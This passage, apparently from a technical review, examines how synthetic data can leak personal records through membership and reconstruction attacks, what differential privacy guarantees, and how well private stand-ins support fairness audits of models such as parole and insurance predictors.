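The outlier problem also works differently in text. Models memorize strange passages especially well, so the attack on the model improved as canaries became stranger. But a model asked for ordinary movie reviews rarely writes anything strange, and the attack on the generated text eventually did no better than guessing. Meeus and colleagues therefore tried canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending, much as a routine medical letter might end with a rare diagnosis. For movie reviews, this raised the chance of ranking a planted canary above an unplanted one from 67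 to 76 percent. It did not help at a false positive rate of 1 percent, where the attack caught 6.9 percent of these canaries and 8.1 percent of those that were unusual throughout.

Language models can generate tables too, and they write each number as a string of digits. According to *When Tables Leak* (2025), they can repeat digit patterns memorized from the originals, and an attacker can detect this from the synthetic table alone. Ordinary attacks miss these repeated patterns because they treat the entries as quantities, so 48,217 and 48,218 count as nearly the same. But an exact match on a long account number is strong evidence that the number was in the training data.

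### Leaks and coincidences

If a real person's phone number appears in generated text, the model may have memorized it or may have produced it by chance. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, developed at Google, that distinguishes the two cases. It requires only the generated data, the originals and a held-out set, with no planted records or shadow models.

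The developer splits the real records at random and makes the synthetic data from one half. A program then lists details that belong to only one person, such as a phone number or an unusual run of words, and counts how many from each half appear in the synthetic data. Matches with the held-out half, which Amin and colleagues call phantom disclosures, must be coincidences unless those records were already in the underlying language model's training data.

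In one test, researchers trained a small language model on financial documents containing fictitious personal details. The synthetic documents contained 763 of these details, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half. Since the halves were about equal in size, roughly 271 of the 492 would have appeared even if the model had not been trained on them, which leaves about 221 real leaks. Counting all 763 matches as leaks would have overstated the number more than threefold.

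The same counts give a lower bound on ε. If a generator satisfies differential privacy with a given ε and the halves are equal, the expected share of matches that come from the training half is at most

1 / (1 + e^(−ε)).

This is 50 percent when ε is 0 and 73 percent when ε is 1. A share well above the limit shows that the true ε is larger, once the test allows for chance. (When Amin and colleagues trained the model with differential privacy, the matches were split about evenly.)

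The method found the most leakage in paraphrases. Amin and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite each record in six collections, with instructions to leave out personal information and avoid copying sentences. In one collection, 121 unique personal details still got through, 116 of them from the training half. For comments on New York Times articles, they tested the comments that were unlike most others and compared texts by meaning instead of wording. The test ranked a comment from the training half above a held-out one 93 percent of the time and gave a lower bound on ε of 5.3. By the formula above, about 99.5 percent or more of the comments it flagged came from the training half.

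High scores are unsurprising here because rewriting produces one artificial comment for each real one. But a version of Meeus and colleagues' planted-record test scored 51 percent on the same comments, barely better than guessing. A developer who ran only that test could have concluded that the paraphrases were safe.

A developer could run Amin and colleagues' test with modest resources before handing over any text. An auditor could not repeat it without the originals, so would have to trust the developer's random split and counts.

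### Measuring leakage by reconstruction

Membership tests give only yes-or-no answers, which limits how much leakage they can prove. An attacker who guesses correctly on all 100 of 100 records shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that ε is at least about 3.5. Chourasia, Zhao and Javaid (2025), in *One-Run Privacy Auditing for Structured Generative and Foundation Models*, calculate that a perfect score on a million records would raise this lower bound to only 12.7.

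An attack experiment can measure reconstruction by treating each generated record as a guess at an original. The developer trains the generator on random points in a space with one dimension per attribute, then checks how close the generated points come to them. For example, with one secret training point and 1,000 generated points, the developer draws a ball filling a billionth of the space around each generated point. If the generated points did not depend on the secret point, the chance that it lies in one of the balls would be at most one in a million. Differential privacy allows this chance to grow by a factor of at most e^ε. If the secret point does lie in a ball, the developer can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that e^ε is at least 50,000, so ε is at least 10.8.

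Chourasia and colleagues trained six generators on 100 random points with 60 dimensions. The lower bound on ε was 0 for CTGAN, between 0.04 and 4.42 for four others, and 57.5 for Tabula, which is built on a language model. An ε of 57.5 offers no meaningful protection because it allows a probability to grow by a factor of more than 10²⁴.

These numbers show how readily a generator memorizes when it has little else to learn. The generators trained on only 100 random points, which have no overall pattern, and went through them a thousand times or more. The same generator might leak far less from a hospital's 50,000 records. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a generator is safe, either. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, CTGAN's output exposed the Dutch person through one rare category, and a distance over 60 random numbers would not detect that kind of leak.

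### An auditor's position

Defenders of synthetic data can object that many of these attacks assume more knowledge than a real attacker would have. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* argues that existing attacks either assume unrealistic conditions or are too weak to distinguish safer generators from riskier ones. Attacks that use shadow models require knowledge of the generator and access to similar data, and Meeus and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the original data except which canaries it included.

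The objection applies more to a thief than to an auditor. An auditor would often ask how the developer made the stand-in, because the answer affects how far to trust it. The auditor may also hold similar data from earlier audits or public sources, but would not already know nearly all the originals. Running a thousand shadow models for one person is also a lot of work, so the most plausible victim is someone the attacker already has a reason to look for.

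Generated data is much safer for most people than the original records with the names removed. Someone who has those records can often find a person's whole record from a few known facts, as Sweeney found William Weld's. A successful membership attack on generated data reveals only that the person's record was in the training data, and for most of the people Yao and colleagues tested, the attack was not much better than guessing.

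The evidence is less clear on whether generated data beats careful anonymization. Stadler and colleagues compared it with the approach used by England's National Health Service, which makes values coarser and removes rare ones, and found that generated data gave no better balance between privacy and usefulness. Scassola and colleagues, who work for Aindo, a company that makes a synthetic data generator, found that generators did better than adding noise to the real records. The two findings are compatible because noise damages every record, while removing rare values deals directly with the outliers who are most at risk. That removal would most affect auditors looking for rare groups.

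## What differential privacy guarantees, and at what cost

A differential privacy guarantee limits every possible attack, not just those that have been tried. It rests on a proof about the procedure that generates the synthetic data. No one can tell from a table of synthetic patient records whether its maker added the right amount of noise, so an auditor who receives only the table has to take the stated ε on trust.

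### The definition

Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset, makes some random choices and produces a stand-in. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible stand-ins,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The left side is the probability that the procedure, applied to D, produces a stand-in that belongs to S. The right side is the same probability for D′, multiplied by e^ε, plus δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the two probabilities must be equal whichever record is missing, so the stand-in can't depend on the originals. At ε = 1, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8, about 3,000 times.

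The δ allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that published each real record with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet it would expose about 50 people in a dataset of 50,000. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey written mostly at Google, sets δ below one divided by the number of records. One of its formulas gives a δ of about 7 in a million for 50,000 records. The survey treats an ε below 10 as reasonable and an ε below 1 as strong.

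### What an attacker can still learn

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Suppose an attacker has a rule for deciding from the stand-in whether a certain woman's hospital record is in the original data. Let S be all the stand-ins that lead the attacker to answer yes. If her record is in the data, the probability of a yes is the true positive rate, and if it isn't, the probability of a yes is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

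true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

Take a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and ignore δ. At ε = 1, the attacker can catch at most 0.27 percent of members. At ε = 8, the formula gives 298 percent, which is no limit at all. (Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97 percent, which is hardly better.)

The same factor limits how certain the attacker can become. By Bayes' rule, once the attacker has seen the stand-in, the odds that the woman is in the data equal the earlier odds times the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most e^ε. An attacker who starts from even odds can therefore be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain that she is in the data.

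| ε | Most members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | Highest certainty from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

How certain an attacker can become depends heavily on their initial suspicion. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, it can rise to at most 23 percent with an ε of 8, and to 0.03 percent with an ε of 1. All these limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset and has unlimited computing power.

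### Later processing and repeated releases

Nothing an auditor or a thief does with the stand-in afterwards can weaken the guarantee. Suppose someone runs a program on the stand-in, perhaps to train a model or carry out an attack. Each possible result corresponds to the set of stand-ins that would produce it. The definition already limits the probability of every set of stand-ins, so it limits the probability of every result in the same way. If the program makes random choices, the argument applies to each choice separately.

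This also means that a developer can draw any number of artificial records from a private generator without weakening the guarantee, as long as the program does not use the originals again. If the developer uses the originals again to make a second stand-in for another auditor, the two auditors can combine what they received, and the two values of ε add up.

Adding up the ε values overstates the privacy loss when the data is used many times with a small ε each time. For 100 uses with ε = 0.1 each, the sum is 10, but a sharper formula that Ponomareva and colleagues quote gives about 5.9, with 1 in 100,000 added to δ. Formulas like this one make it possible to train a model privately in thousands of small steps.

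### People and works with many records

The basic guarantee covers one record. Removing one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k records can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows too. A person with five records and a nominal ε of 1 therefore has an effective ε of 5, and an attacker who starts from even odds can become 99.3 percent certain that her records are in the data.

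A developer can avoid this by treating everything from one person as a single record and capping how much each person contributes. Ponomareva and colleagues favor this approach but warn that real data rarely has labels good enough to support it. People may have several accounts or share one. An email may contain the phone number of someone who neither sent nor received it, and a whole family may write about one relative's illness.

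For text, the developer also has to decide what counts as a record. If each record is a paragraph, the guarantee covers single paragraphs rather than whole articles, so the same ε gives an article less protection. A novel cut into 200 passages has an effective ε of 200 if each passage is one record with ε = 1. If a thousand websites have copied the novel, the guarantee for it is meaningless. Removing duplicates first helps with exact copies, but not with reviews and summaries that each repeat a little of the text.

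### Noisy tables

To protect a count, such as the number of diabetics, a procedure can add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, a change small enough for the noise to hide. The size of the noise doesn't depend on the count, so it barely affects a count of 10,000 but can heavily distort a count of 5. This is why the smallest group in Yuan and Wang's toy table changed the most in proportion to its size.

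When records have many attributes, the accuracy of the synthetic data depends on which counts the procedure measures. Records with 20 yes-or-no attributes, for example, have about a million possible combinations. One approach adds noise at ε = 1 to the count for each combination and generates records to match. Finding how many people have diabetes then requires adding up about 524,000 noisy counts, and the errors accumulate to around 1,000 people. If the procedure instead measures only the 20 single-attribute counts and splits the same ε among them, the typical error is about 28 people, but those counts don't show which attributes occur together.

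The best practical methods choose what to measure as they go. One of them, AIM, begins with a rough estimate of the data. In each round it picks a small table, such as age by diagnosis, on which the current estimate is badly wrong. It adds noise to this choice because the choice depends on the original data. It then measures the table, again with noise, and adjusts the estimate to fit all the measurements so far. After the last round, it draws artificial records from the estimate. AIM did better than neural-network generators in most of the comparisons that Ponomareva and colleagues review. The exceptions were two datasets chosen for their complicated interactions.

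No method of this kind is guaranteed to preserve a pattern it didn't measure. A developer who knows which tables an auditor needs can use the privacy budget on those, but the auditor may then get poor answers to later questions.

### Noisy gradients

For images and text, developers usually train a generator with DP-SGD, a differentially private version of ordinary training. At each step, the program takes a random batch of records and computes how each one would change the model. It shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length, which limits each record's influence. Then it adds up the changes, adds noise in proportion to that maximum length, and updates the model. The resulting generator and everything it produces are differentially private.

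Adding noise at every step makes training slow and computationally demanding, so most developers start with a model already trained on public data and use the private records only to adjust it. The guarantee doesn't cover the public data. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) presents FETA-Pro, a method that uses no public data. It first trains an image generator on noisy averages of the private photographs and on images that match a noisy summary of the photographs' overall patterns, then trains it with DP-SGD.

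### Querying an existing model

Private Evolution requires no training. The developer uses an existing image model to generate a batch of random pictures. For each private photograph, the program finds the picture it most resembles and adds one to that picture's count. The program then adds noise to the counts. Since each photograph adds only one to a single count, a little noise is enough to hide its contribution. The program keeps the pictures with the highest counts, uses the model to generate variations on them, and repeats the process, without ever giving the model a private photograph.

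Ponomareva and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, Private Evolution at ε = 0.67 matched the general look of the originals about as well as earlier private methods did at ε ≈ 32. It can also work with as few as 100 private images, far too few for DP-SGD. But it can only select from images the existing model can generate. On microscope images of tissue, which differ from most of the model's training images, a classifier trained on Private Evolution's output was 79.6 percent accurate at ε ≈ 7.6, compared with 91.1 percent at ε = 10 when a generator was trained privately.

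### Private distillation

Researchers have added noise at several points in distillation. DP-KIP computes how each private record would change the distilled images, then limits the size of those changes and adds noise to them, as DP-SGD does with gradients. Private set generation adds noise to the gradients of the real photographs before altering the distilled images to match them. A later method, NDPDC, does the same with the photographs' features.

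All three go back to the original data at every step. *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (Zheng, Dasu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is inefficient, because a long optimization uses the data many times, and each use then needs more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee. Its method, Dosser, stores 10,000 noisy measurements of the data, then improves the distilled images over 200,000 steps using only those measurements, which causes no further privacy loss. Dosser also uses images from the public generator Stable Diffusion to identify the most informative features, and measures only those.

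*DP-GENG* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) combines distillation with a private generator. The method starts from the generator's images, whereas ordinary distillation often starts from real photographs. The generated images also train the networks that extract features, so those networks need no further access to the originals. The method then matches the features of the synthetic images to noisy features of the real photographs. A separate, privately trained model keeps the noise from pushing an image toward the wrong class, such as a cat toward the class of dogs.

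### Accuracy on images

The table compares the CIFAR-10 accuracy of models trained on different private stand-ins. Each distilled set contains 50 images per class, and FETA-Pro's generated set contains 60,000 images in all. The last column shows whether the method used a model trained on outside images.

| Stand-in | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | Outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FETA-Pro (generated) | 37.9% | 47.0% | no |
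| Private set generation | 35.9% | 47.2% | no |
| NDPDC | 42.6% | 53.9% | no |
| Dosser | 52.3% | 61.0% | yes |
| DP-GENG | 55.9% | 65.5% | yes |

Shi and colleagues compare these results with ordinary feature matching, which reached 63.0 percent without any privacy. DP-GENG loses 7 points against it at ε = 1 and nothing at ε = 10. But feature matching is an old method. Guo and colleagues' non-private set of the same size reached 76.1 percent, 20 points above DP-GENG at ε = 1. All 50,000 real photographs gave 84.8 percent on a similar small network, which is 29 points above DP-GENG at ε = 1.

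DP-KIP did far worse in a comparison by Zheng, Dasu and colleagues. At ε = 1, its accuracy was 16.8 percent with 10 images per class and 9.5 percent with 50, while random guessing would give 10 percent. A rival team produced these figures, so they may not show the method at its best.

Some of the accuracy of the better methods comes from the outside images. When Shi and colleagues replaced DP-GENG's generator with one not trained on public data, accuracy at ε = 10 fell from 65.5 to 56.4 percent. Using outside images is a problem for an auditor, though not for someone who only wants to train a classifier, because the stand-in then partly reflects other people's pictures instead of the developer's data.

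Small classes lose the most accuracy. CIFAR-100 has only 500 photographs per class, against 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so each photograph has ten times the influence on its class average and the procedure needs correspondingly more noise. DP-GENG reached 25.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, compared with 43.6 percent for ordinary feature matching. Accuracy is much higher for simple pictures. A model trained on FETA-Pro's artificial handwritten digits recognized 97.3 percent of real ones at ε = 1.

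Shi and colleagues also ran the LiRA membership attack on models trained on the 50-image sets. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack identified 0.82 percent of members when the sets were made with ordinary feature matching. With DP-GENG, it identified 0.10 percent at ε = 1, the same as guessing, and 0.14 percent at ε = 10. The formal limit at ε = 10 would have allowed it to identify nearly every member.

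### Accuracy on text

Developers usually make differentially private synthetic text by fine-tuning a language model with DP-SGD and having it write new documents. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the best method for developers with enough data and computing power, though it requires records from at least tens of thousands of people. They also call comparisons between published results "largely meaningless" when one team protects whole documents and another protects paragraphs.

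Progress on text has lagged behind progress on tables. According to *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026), methods with a formal guarantee often produce repetitive or incoherent text. For example, *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) reports tests of two versions of DP-BART, a model that rewrites texts with noise added, on Reddit posts about mental health. The unprotected baseline scored 0.393 on what appears to be a measure of coherence. The rewritten posts scored 0.184 and 0.098 at ε = 250, and about 0.33 at ε = 1,500.

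An ε of 250 offers no meaningful protection. But DP-BART's values of ε are not comparable with a generator's. DP-BART protects each post separately, so it needs far more noise than a generator, which can hide a post among thousands of others.

### Too many accurate answers

Better methods could narrow some of these gaps, but not all of them. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who answers too many questions too accurately gives away the data. Suppose a custodian has confidential records of whether each of 50,000 people has a certain disease. The custodian answers every question of the form "How many people in this group have it?" with an error of at most 500.

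The attacker looks for any list of 50,000 guesses that fits all the answers to within 500. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Some people may be wrongly marked yes in the attacker's list. The true count of yeses in this group is zero, and the count in the attacker's list is the size of the group. Both are within 500 of the custodian's answer, so the group has at most 1,000 members. By the same argument, at most 1,000 people are wrongly marked no. The attacker is therefore wrong about at most 2,000 people and right about at least 96 percent.

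This version of the attack needs an impossible number of questions. Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical version that needs only somewhat more questions than there are people. It works only if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people (about 224 here). Abowd and colleagues' reconstruction of census records from published tables exploits the same weakness.

A stand-in is especially vulnerable to this problem because anyone who holds it can use it to answer as many questions as they like. If its records include details such as birth dates, which pick out groups of real people, it can't be accurate about all those groups and still protect their privacy. The maker of a private stand-in therefore has to choose where it will be inaccurate.

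### Accurate stand-ins that nobody can compute

Ponomareva and colleagues describe private methods whose error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so with unlimited computing time, a stand-in could answer a huge number of questions fairly accurately. But these methods have to keep track of every possible record, and the number of possible records doubles with each yes-or-no attribute.

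Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved in 2011 that no program can produce a differentially private stand-in for every dataset in reasonable time, even if the stand-in only has to be roughly right about how often each pair of attributes occurs together. Their proof assumes that certain standard cryptographic tools are secure.

The proof uses a dataset in which every record is a message with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An accurate stand-in must also consist mostly of validly signed messages. The procedure that generated it either copied those messages from the originals, which isn't private, or forged new signatures, which is supposed to be infeasible. Ullman and Vadhan added a way to break the signature check into tests that each involve only two attributes.

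Hospital records don't contain puzzles like this, and methods such as AIM handle pairs of attributes in ordinary data well. The result also applies only to making a dataset. Answering the same questions one by one with added noise is easy, because there are not many pairs. A developer can therefore avoid the difficulty that may arise in making a stand-in by giving the auditor noisy answers instead.

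Another limit applies if the stand-in must be accurate on a much broader class of questions, covering every quantity that changes gradually as the records change. No amount of computing can remove this limit. With n records and d numerical attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable error is of the order of 1/n^(1/d). For a million records, this is 0.001 with two attributes, 0.25 with ten and 0.5 with twenty, which is too large to be useful.

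### The case for a larger ε

The accuracy figures give developers a reason to choose an ε of 8 or 10, where the limits in the first table offer almost no protection. Real attacks at these values usually succeed much less than the limits allow, as LiRA did against DP-GENG. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) argues that much of this gap comes from how people convert ε into risk.

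A single pair of ε and δ only roughly summarizes the protection the noise provides. The full description is a curve that gives the highest true positive rate any membership attack could reach at each false positive rate. For a procedure that adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise once, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the curve limits an attacker to catching about 8 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, while the limit from ε and δ alone is 99.97 percent. If a record is equally likely to be a member or not, the attacker can guess correctly at most about 80 percent of the time.

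Kulynych and colleagues prove that the same curve also limits three other attacks: singling out a person's record (which they treat as re-identification), inferring an unknown attribute, and reconstructing a record. For each attack, the baseline is the attacker's chance of success without the stand-in. The attacker's chance with the stand-in is at most the true positive rate on the curve where the false positive rate equals the baseline. With the noise in the example above, an attacker who had a 0.1 percent chance of guessing a patient's exact record without the stand-in would have at most an 8 percent chance with it.

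They applied this to the state-level figures from the 2020 US census, which have an ε of 10.6. Under a standard conversion, an attacker's chance of success could rise by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case. A more careful earlier method lowers that limit to 73 points, and theirs lowers it to 52. The worst case is an attacker who already had a fair chance of success. For Gaussian noise of about the same strength, an attacker with a baseline of 1 in 10,000 could reach about 1 percent, which is a hundredfold increase but means the attacker would still almost always be wrong.

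More exact accounting also lets a developer add less noise for the same level of risk. Kulynych and colleagues privately trained a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences, allowing the worst-case risk to rise by at most 15 points. With an earlier method of accounting, the model was right 52 percent of the time. With their own method, they needed about 20 percent less noise, and accuracy rose to 70 percent.

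Two of the researchers argue more directly for larger values of ε in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published by SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data. They say that useful results often require an ε of 5 to 10, and that in one setting the usual conversion from ε gives a risk of 99 percent when the true maximum is 26 percent. They add that even an ε of 100 often limits practical attacks well, but this is an experimental finding, not a guarantee.

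The argument seems sound, and it supports a larger ε in some cases. But a developer who reports only "ε = 8" can't rely on it, because the curve depends on the kind of noise and on how many times the procedure used the data. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that a developer could make a release look safer by basing the baseline on an attacker who knows unrealistically little. An auditor who already holds similar data has a higher baseline than a stranger. A 52-point rise is also a serious risk for anyone to whom the worst case applies.

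### Facts and secrets outside the guarantee

Differential privacy does not hide facts that would come out the same if any one person's record were removed, such as a drug's side effects. Learning such facts is not a leak under the rule that Abowd and colleagues applied to the census.

Differential privacy for individual documents does not hide a developer's data mixture. Suppose a training set has 10 million documents and 2.3 million come from one news archive. Protecting that count at ε = 1 changes it by about one document, so the published share is still 23.0000 percent. Hiding the share would mean treating the whole archive as one record, which requires noise on the scale of 2.3 million documents. Private training typically needs tens of thousands of records, and few developers have that many sources to count as records. In practice, the developer would have to leave the sources out of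 the stand-in or distort their proportions, and an auditor could then learn nothing reliable about the mixture.

### Errors in the code

The proof applies to the procedure as written, and the program may do something else. DPGEN, a method for generating private images, was published with a privacy guarantee, but other researchers later showed that its trained model was not differentially private and listed several sources of leakage. Ponomareva and colleagues also cite a study of programs based on PATE-GAN, a complicated design in which many models vote. The study found that bugs in several of the programs had weakened or invalidated the guarantee. Ordinary efficiency tricks can also weaken it. For example, programs that train language models often pack several short texts into one training example, which changes what counts as a record.

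Developers can also forget to count some uses of the data. Finding the range of an attribute, filling in missing values and trying different settings all use the originals. Shi and colleagues, for example, count three uses in their total ε, but they set two of the noise levels by repeated trials, adjusting each until the generated pictures or the trained model reached a target quality. If those trials used the private photographs, the true ε is higher than the one they state. The true ε is probably also higher than stated for Thakur and colleagues' condensed patient records.

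Leak tests can catch some of these mistakes. Amin and colleagues compare how well the synthetic data matches records the generator used and records that were held out, which gives a lower bound on ε. If that bound is 5 for a generator with a stated ε of 1, there is an error in the code or the privacy accounting.

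## Audit simulations on stand-ins

A stand-in that protects privacy is still useless to an auditor if it leads to the wrong finding. Several teams have checked for this by simulating audits, in which they calculate the answer from real records and from a stand-in, then compare the two. The simulations mostly test whether a model treats groups of people differently, not what its training data contained. They are relevant to both questions because both require a stand-in that preserves the links between people's group and their other attributes.

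### Parole and health insurance

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models. One predicts which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia will reoffend within three years, and the auditor checks whether it treats Black and White parolees differently. The other predicts which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers have public health insurance, so that an agency can direct help to those without it. For this model, the auditor compares White residents with Black and Native American residents. In both cases, the hypothetical developer trained the model on 70 percent of the records and set aside the rest (7,750 parolees and 66,525 New Yorkers) for the audit.

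For parole, the auditor measures the racial gap in how often the model predicts a new offense. If the model predicts one for 74 percent of Black parolees and 67 percent of White parolees, the gap is 0.07. For insurance, the auditor measures the racial gap in the model's predictions separately among people with and without public insurance, then averages the two. Because both models had fairly small gaps, the researchers also made versions with large ones by relabeling people's race so that 95 percent of those with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group.

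The auditor had one of three levels of access:

- Counts only. For each group, the developer reports how many people did and didn't reoffend (or have insurance), and how many of each the model predicted correctly. It adds random noise to these counts for differential privacy.
- Individual records, together with the model's predictions.
- Individual records without predictions. The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, and trains a copy on 70 percent of the records received.

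Even the first level can provide useful evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts (without noise) when it investigated a model that the tax administration used to detect childcare-benefit fraud. Its comparison served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

The researchers repeated each audit on 100 random splits of the data. They then calculated the range that contained 95 percent of the results when the auditor had the complete real audit set. The table shows how often an auditor with less or worse data got a result inside that range. In the rows on records, the auditor also has the model's predictions.

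| What the auditor received | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts (ε = 1), full audit set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy counts (ε = 1), 1,000 people | 65% | 52% | 32% | 20% |
| 30% of the real records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of the real records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Synthetic records, Gaussian copula | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
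| Synthetic records, CTGAN | 3% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Synthetic records, CopulaGAN | 6% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Synthetic records, PrivBayes (ε = 1) | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The noise did little harm at ε = 1, where it typically changes each count by about 1, which hardly matters among thousands of people. Results were worse with only 1,000 people, but mostly because the sample was small. Real samples of about 1,550 parolees, with no noise, did no better (59 and 50 percent). For the full audit sets, noise became a problem only at ε = 0.05, where it typically changes each count by about 20.

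A result outside the range isn't necessarily a wrong verdict, because the range is very narrow when the audit set is large. Even samples of 20,000 real New Yorkers fell outside it about a third of the time. Small samples can mislead an auditor more seriously. When the true gap was 0.07 to the disadvantage of Black parolees, more than 10 percent of the results from samples of 1,000 pointed the other way, as did 25 percent of those from samples of 500. (These figures pool many resamplings and 100 separately trained models, which widens the spread. Sampling error alone would reverse the sign in roughly 1 of 100 samples of 1,000.)

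Small samples don't explain why the synthetic records did so badly. The insurance generators learned from 20,000 real records and produced 20,000 synthetic ones. With 20,000 real records, 64 to 70 percent of results fell inside the range, compared with 0 to 7 percent with the synthetic records. Privacy noise wasn't the main cause either, since only PrivBayes added any.

Whenever there was a real gap, the synthetic records made it look smaller. Data from PrivBayes suggested equal treatment whatever the size of the real gap. PrivBayes scored 84 percent on one other measure, presumably because the true gap there was close to zero. Data from the other three generators partly reflected the difference between small and large gaps. Zaccour and colleagues don't publish a rate of wrong verdicts for synthetic data, but they say synthetic data often led the auditor to miss a real disparity and advise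 against using it in place of real data.

Training a copy of the model did not help an auditor who had synthetic records. With real records, the copy worked about as well as having the model's predictions, as long as the auditor had enough records left over for the comparison. For parole, the auditor would have needed about 160 percent more records than the audit set contained.

The large-gap versions may be a harsher test than most real audits. Relabeling ties race directly to the model's prediction, and the paper doesn't say whether the generators had access to the predictions. If they did not, a generator could reproduce the gap only by getting the combined effect of many attributes right. But the synthetic records also did badly on the small gaps, which were real.

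### Is an error of 0.1 small?

Yuan and Wang reached a more favorable conclusion from similar results. They made 100 private synthetic versions, at ε = 1, of each of three datasets: Adult census data (about 30,000 people), COMPAS (about 7,000 criminal defendants), and Diabetes (about 100,000 patients). They then ran ready-made prediction models on the real and synthetic data and compared six gaps between women and men, including gaps in how often the model makes a positive prediction, how often it is right overall, and how often its positive predictions are right.

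For every model, the gaps in the synthetic data differed from the real ones by less than 0.1 on average. Yuan and Wang conclude that synthetic data is a good approximation for fairness audits. But the real gaps were only about 0.1 on average, so an auditor who reported every gap as zero without looking at any data would have been almost as accurate. The table compares the two approaches, using averages and counts calculated from their published results.

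| Model audited | Average error with synthetic data | Average error if every gap is reported as zero | Real gaps above 0.1 | Synthetic gaps above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.078 | 0.092 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Adult, nearest neighbors | 0.095 | 0.111 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.073 | 0.087 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
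| Diabetes, random forest | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

An auditor who objected to gaps above 0.1 would have found 12 in the real data and none in the synthetic data. For the random forest on Adult, the gap between women and men in how often the model predicts a high income was 0.193 in the real data and 0.011 in the synthetic data. The largest error was for logistic regression, where the gap in how often positive predictions were right was 0.346 in the real data and 0.031 in the synthetic data.

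Synthetic data can also make a gap look larger than it is. Among COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend, the rate at which the model wrongly predicted reoffending differed between women and men by 0.025 in the original data and by 0.080 in the synthetic data. An auditor who used the synthetic data and tolerated gaps of up to 0.05 would have wrongly accused the developer.

The error an auditor can accept depends on the rule. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) treats 0.2 as the largest tolerable gap, based on a common standard that one group's success rate should be at least 80 percent of the other's. But a gap of 0.2 meets that standard only if the better-off group succeeds 100 percent of the time. If 30 percent of men get a loan, the standard requires that at least 24 percent of women do, so the largest tolerable gap is 0.06, and an average error of 0.08 is too large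 to check for it.

Yuan and Wang attribute some of the errors to what their generator leaves out. Its input includes the real outcomes, such as who reoffended, but not the model's predictions, because the auditor makes the synthetic data before receiving the model. It also preserves the relationships between only some pairs of attributes, which it selects automatically. When they set it to preserve the relationship between sex and the real outcome, the results for COMPAS improved.

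### Telling the generator what to keep

In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' design, the auditor tells the developer which group to examine and how many records to provide. The developer runs its model on its own records and adds each prediction as an extra column. It then fits a private generator to the result and sends the auditor synthetic records that include predictions, so the auditor never queries the model.

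The first experiment shows why an auditor would want the developer's data. A model trained on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 was audited with data from each of the other states. The true gap between women and men was 0.01, but estimates from other states were off by 0.13 on average. Data from Nebraska, Utah and four other states would have led to the wrong verdict.

One audit simulation used two generators, MST and AIM, on Adult and on a newer census collection with 378,816 people. Both generators were set to preserve how often each combination of group, real outcome and prediction occurs, along with 12 other pairs of attributes chosen at random. At ε = 10, the synthetic data gave gaps close to the real ones on three fairness measures, even with a modest number of records. The estimates became less accurate as ε fell, and for the newer census data they were unstable at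 intermediate values of ε.

These results are encouraging for the auditor but less so for the people in the data, because an ε of 10 guarantees them almost no privacy. The comparison also used a weak baseline, an auditor that made up profiles by choosing each attribute at random, which produces many implausible people.

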